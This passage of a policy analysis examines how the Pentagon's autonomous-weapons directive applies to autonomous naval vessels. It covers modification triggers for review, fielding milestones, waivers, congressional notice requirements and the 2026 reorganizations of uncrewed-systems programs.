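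Supporters and critics agree that the 2023 text made the review easier to complete. Scharre notes that the 2012 text did not make clear where a program should apply. Programs now send requests to the under secretary for policy, marked for the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office. Michael Klare told Breaking Defense that the clearer process was meant to give commanders and project managers "a green light". Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots objected that it was "not a policy of self-restraint". Both are probably right. A clear procedure helps a well-designed weapon pass review, and it also makes it harder for a program to claim it did not know it needed one.

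### Changes that trigger a review

The rule for weapons with two modes also applies when the Navy adds an autonomous mode to a vessel already in service. The directive includes autonomous weapons that are "modifications of an existing non-autonomous weapon system". Unless an exemption covered the new mode, the Navy would need approval before starting its formal development and again before putting it into service.

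The officials' approval of an autonomous vessel also has limits. In what Scharre calls a particularly consequential addition, the 2023 text requires both reviews again when a modified version differs substantially from the approved one in any of five ways. On a hunting vessel, these could include:

- **Algorithms:** the Navy replaces radar-based target recognition with software that relies on cameras.
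- **Missions:** a vessel approved to block a strait now escorts convoys.
- **Operating environment:** a vessel approved for the open Pacific moves to the crowded Persian Gulf.
- **Targets:** the software now looks for minelayers as well as missile boats.
- **Expected countermeasures:** the enemy is likely to use decoys that the original tests did not include.

The difference must be large enough to put the vessel outside "the scope of what was previously approved". Whether it is depends largely on how the officials word their first approval. If they approve a vessel for use against missile boats in any ocean, the Navy can move it freely, but the officials will know less about where it will operate. A narrow approval gives them more control but creates more work for everyone.

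The rule is harder to apply when the Navy does not alter the vessel. Suppose a commander wants to move an approved vessel from the Pacific to the Persian Gulf with the same software and weapons. The rule covers "modified versions", and this vessel is not modified in the ordinary sense. The better reading is that the vessel still needs a new review if the original approval covered only the Pacific. An earlier approval removes the need for review only if it covers the weapon, and commanders must use each weapon consistently with its approval.

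An enemy could also make an approval out of date by introducing a new decoy. If every new decoy required a new review, the enemy could put the vessel out of action for months. The officials could reduce this problem by approving the vessel for use against a range of likely countermeasures and requiring more tests when a new one appears.

Frequent software updates create a similar difficulty. Before fielding, the officials must verify that the Navy can reprogram the vessel quickly, yet substantially changing its algorithms can require two more reviews. These requirements conflict if the Navy wants to retrain the vessel's target recognition every few weeks to keep up with an enemy, but not if most updates correct mistakes within the approved scope. The directive does not define "substantially", so the Navy would need either an approval that covers the retraining process or regular advice from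 the working group.

None of the five changes triggers senior review of a purely semi-autonomous vessel. The Navy can send it to new waters against new targets without asking the three officials, as long as an operator selects those targets. The ordinary rules on testing and legal review still apply.

### When development and fielding begin

A major acquisition program enters formal development at Milestone B, the decision that moves it from maturing its technology to engineering a product. Smaller programs enter it after the preliminary design review that corresponds to the end of the technology phase. Early research comes before either point. When the 2023 version of the directive came out, Breaking Defense described Sea Hunter and the Overlord ships as still experimental, which would have put them outside the review process regardless of what their software could do.

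These definitions suit a ship that the Navy designs from scratch better than a boat a company has already developed with its own money. If the Navy buys a finished boat with an autonomous attack mode, there may be no government design review to mark the start of formal development. The directive requires both reviews for a weapon that the department will develop and then field. This suggests that a finished boat needs only the review before fielding, by which time the Navy has already chosen the boat and may have paid for it. If the Navy pays the company to adapt the boat's targeting software, the case for requiring both reviews is much stronger.

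Fielding includes making a weapon available for operational use, so it begins before the first attack. A hunting vessel on wartime patrol with its autonomous mode ready to use has already been fielded, even if it never fires.

Exercises do not count as fielding, so a prototype can fire in one without the approval it would need for combat. During RIMPAC 2026, the Navy used a small explosive boat against an empty hulk. Even if the boat had selected the hulk by itself, the attack would not have counted as fielding. The Corsairs that struck Bandar Abbas five days earlier were in operational use, so the exemption for exercises did not cover them.

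The directive's rules on safety and testing also apply to exercises, and a vessel whose program has entered formal development should already have passed the earlier review. A vessel that sails to a tense region for an "experiment" and stays there with live weapons is harder to classify. If commanders could order it into combat at any moment, it is available for operational use, even if the Navy calls the voyage an experiment.

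### Waivers

Four officials may ask the deputy secretary to waive the senior review for an urgent military need: the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the under secretaries for policy, for research and engineering, and for acquisition and sustainment. The Secretary of the Navy is not among them, so the Navy would have to persuade one of the four to make the request.

The Department of Defense made waivers of senior review easier to request in 2023. The 2012 directive listed three officials who could request one, joined by "and", while the 2023 version lists four, joined by "or". As Scharre points out, any one of them can now, in theory, make the request without the others' agreement. Under the older wording, an under secretary for policy who objected to a vessel could probably have blocked both its approval and the waiver request. Now, if the under secretary withholds approval, another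 of the four can still ask the deputy secretary to waive the review.

The waiver requirement also changed slightly, from an urgent military "operational" need in the 2012 text to an urgent military need in the 2023 text. Dropping "operational" may be only stylistic, since neither version defines the term. But the 2012 wording pointed more clearly to a need in a current or imminent operation, so the 2023 wording more easily covers a wish to quickly build up a fleet of attack boats.

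The 2012 text did not allow the deputy secretary to waive the legal review, but the waiver in the 2023 text covers all of Section 4, including the preliminary and final legal reviews.

Even with a waiver, the Navy would still need lawyers to examine a vessel before fielding it. A separate paragraph of the 2023 text, outside the part that the deputy secretary can waive, requires the services to ensure legal reviews of the weapons they buy or modify. A waiver could remove both the requirement to finish that work before the senior officials approve the vessel and the Pentagon general counsel's role in coordinating it. The Navy's own lawyers would then carry more of the responsibility.

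Human Rights Watch lists the waiver among the directive's significant loopholes, and Scharre calls it an "escape clause" from the approval process. Some way to act quickly is reasonable, since a fleet under attack might need a new weapon within days. But the directive sets no time limit on a waiver and does not require a review afterward, so a vessel fielded in an emergency could stay in service for years without the three officials examining it.

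### The record of reviews

In March 2019, more than six years after the first version of the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had been "required to undergo the Senior Review". The Congressional Research Service also found that year that no weapon was known to have gone through it, according to Human Rights Watch.

Breaking Defense took the statement to mean either that no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or that the department had granted waivers. Another explanation is that programs had not always asked whether they needed review, because the acquisition process did not yet require it. The statement is therefore weak evidence that the military had built no weapons of this kind, and better evidence that the review process had not been used.

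By 2023 the department was disclosing even less. Wareham told Breaking Defense that when officials were asked about past use of the process at the January 30 briefing for campaign groups, they said they could not comment on specific weapons. That summer, Horowitz said there were always "lots of conversations" about different systems. In August an unnamed senior official told DefenseScoop, "We have started that process", but would not elaborate because the details were classified.

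The August remark suggests that at least one weapon had entered the process by then or that the department was preparing to review one. It does not show that the officials approved anything or that the weapon was a vessel.

The department has not said whether any vessel has gone through review, so outsiders cannot tell whether the rules are working. If none has, the Navy may have kept all its vessels semi-autonomous or defensive, or it may have interpreted the exemptions broadly. The department could publish the number of reviews, approvals and waivers each year without naming a weapon or revealing what it can do.

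### Oversight by Congress

*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, which the AGORA database of AI laws and policies lists as enacted, requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the congressional defense committees in writing within 30 days of a waiver. The notice must include the reason for the waiver, a description of the weapon and how long the waiver should last. It must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. The requirement also applies to any successor to the directive.

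The requirement to state a duration partly makes up for the directive's lack of a time limit. But if the deputy secretary waived review just before an attack by autonomous boats, the committees might not find out for a month. Section 1061 also does not require notice when the Navy decides that a vessel is exempt, which is likely to happen much more often than a waiver.

Section 1061 also requires the department's annual reports on lethal autonomous weapons to cover legal reviews. The committees should learn from these reports whether any vessel has gone through senior review, even if the public never does.

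Some senators fear that the update the White House ordered will weaken the process. In a June 12, 2026, letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked what would offset the risks if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced human judgment. One of the letter's six questions is whether allies have received briefings about autonomous weapons based in their territory or passing through it, which would apply to an armed vessel that refuels in a foreign port. None of the questions is about how many weapons have gone through senior review or received waivers.

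Gallego set a June 26 deadline for answers. NOTUS reported about a week after his letter, before the deadline, that he had received no reply.

If the Senate Armed Services Committee's defense bill for fiscal year 2027 made the review a legal requirement, the department could not abolish it by revising the directive. Liang writes that the bill would also require weapons to record their target selection data and logic, and would set up a repository for failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The targeting records would help investigators establish whether an operator or a vessel's software had selected a target.

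The bill gives much of the work of checking test results to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the department has proposed cutting by two-thirds. The House committee's version mostly directs the Pentagon to update its own policy.

Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that AI policy can be out of date within six months. This is a fair objection to putting detailed test methods into a statute, which is harder to amend than a directive, but a weaker objection to requiring named officials to approve a weapon before the military uses it. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about the update, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, but he favored a law to protect the human role in decisions about force.

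### Who would submit a vessel now

Under the 2023 text, the Secretary of the Navy submits any Navy vessel that needs senior review. The commander of U.S. Special Operations Command submits that command's vessels, and the directors of defense agencies submit theirs. Two reorganizations in 2026 changed who runs the programs but did not change which officials submit vessels for review.

The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, which Hegseth signed on June 29, 2026, put one official in charge of developing, buying and fielding most of the military's uncrewed systems. These include uncrewed surface vessels, except those in the Navy's current medium vessel program and existing major acquisition programs. For the other vessels, this official decides when a program can move to its next stage and when it is ready for mass production, and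 can halt fielding.

The memo gives the manager precedence over everyone except the secretary and deputy secretary on acquisition matters, but it does not mention Directive 3000.09 or give the manager power to approve an autonomous weapon in place of the three officials. The argument that this precedence covers the senior review is weak, because the directive requires senior approval in addition to compliance with the acquisition rules, and the memo keeps the under secretary for policy in charge of policy. The manager therefore cannot release a vessel without the three officials' approval, but can stop one they have approved.

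The new arrangement doesn't break the directive's rules, but it may still affect the review in practice. The manager responsible for quick delivery reports to Deputy Secretary Stephen Feinberg (Breaking Defense, 2026), who also decides whether to waive the review. The memo tells the rest of the department that "speed of execution is paramount". It also creates an executive board under the deputy secretary. The board's named members include three of the four officials who can request a waiver, but not the under secretary for policy.

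In July 2026, a Pentagon spokesperson would not say whether anyone was filling the job in the interim, according to DefenseScoop's *Hegseth realigning DOD’s scattered unmanned and autonomy work under new drone boss*. The Navy created its own portfolio manager position for robotic and autonomous systems on August 5. The Department of the Navy (2026) named Christopher Miller as acting manager, reporting to William Toti, who was performing the duties of the under secretary of the Navy.

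The table shows who would probably handle each kind of vessel. The right column follows the directive, and the middle column is partly inferred from the two announcements.

| Vessel | Who would direct the program | Who would submit it for senior review |
|---|---|---|
| The Navy's current medium vessel | The Navy's portfolio manager | The Secretary of the Navy |
| A small attack boat for the fleet | The Pentagon's portfolio manager, working with the Navy's | The Secretary of the Navy |
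| An explosive boat for special forces | The Pentagon's portfolio manager, working with Special Operations Command | The commander of Special Operations Command |
| A vessel that Autonomous Warfare Command develops itself | The new command, if it gains the authority | The directive names nobody |

The last row concerns the command that Hegseth announced in September 2026. Vincent reported that a November 30 memo calls for the Pentagon to send the president its choice of commander by January 7, 2027, and for the command to begin initial operations by October 1. Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities", which could let it buy its own equipment. Creating the command requires legislation, but the memo's signers wrote that the secretary could delegate existing authorities if Congress did not act.

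Special Operations Command, which buys some of its own equipment, is the only combatant command that the directive lists among those who submit weapons for review. If Autonomous Warfare Command gains similar powers, the department should add its commander to the list. Otherwise the new command, which Hegseth wants to lead the military's use of autonomous weapons, could develop an armed vessel and the directive would not make anyone there responsible for submitting it.
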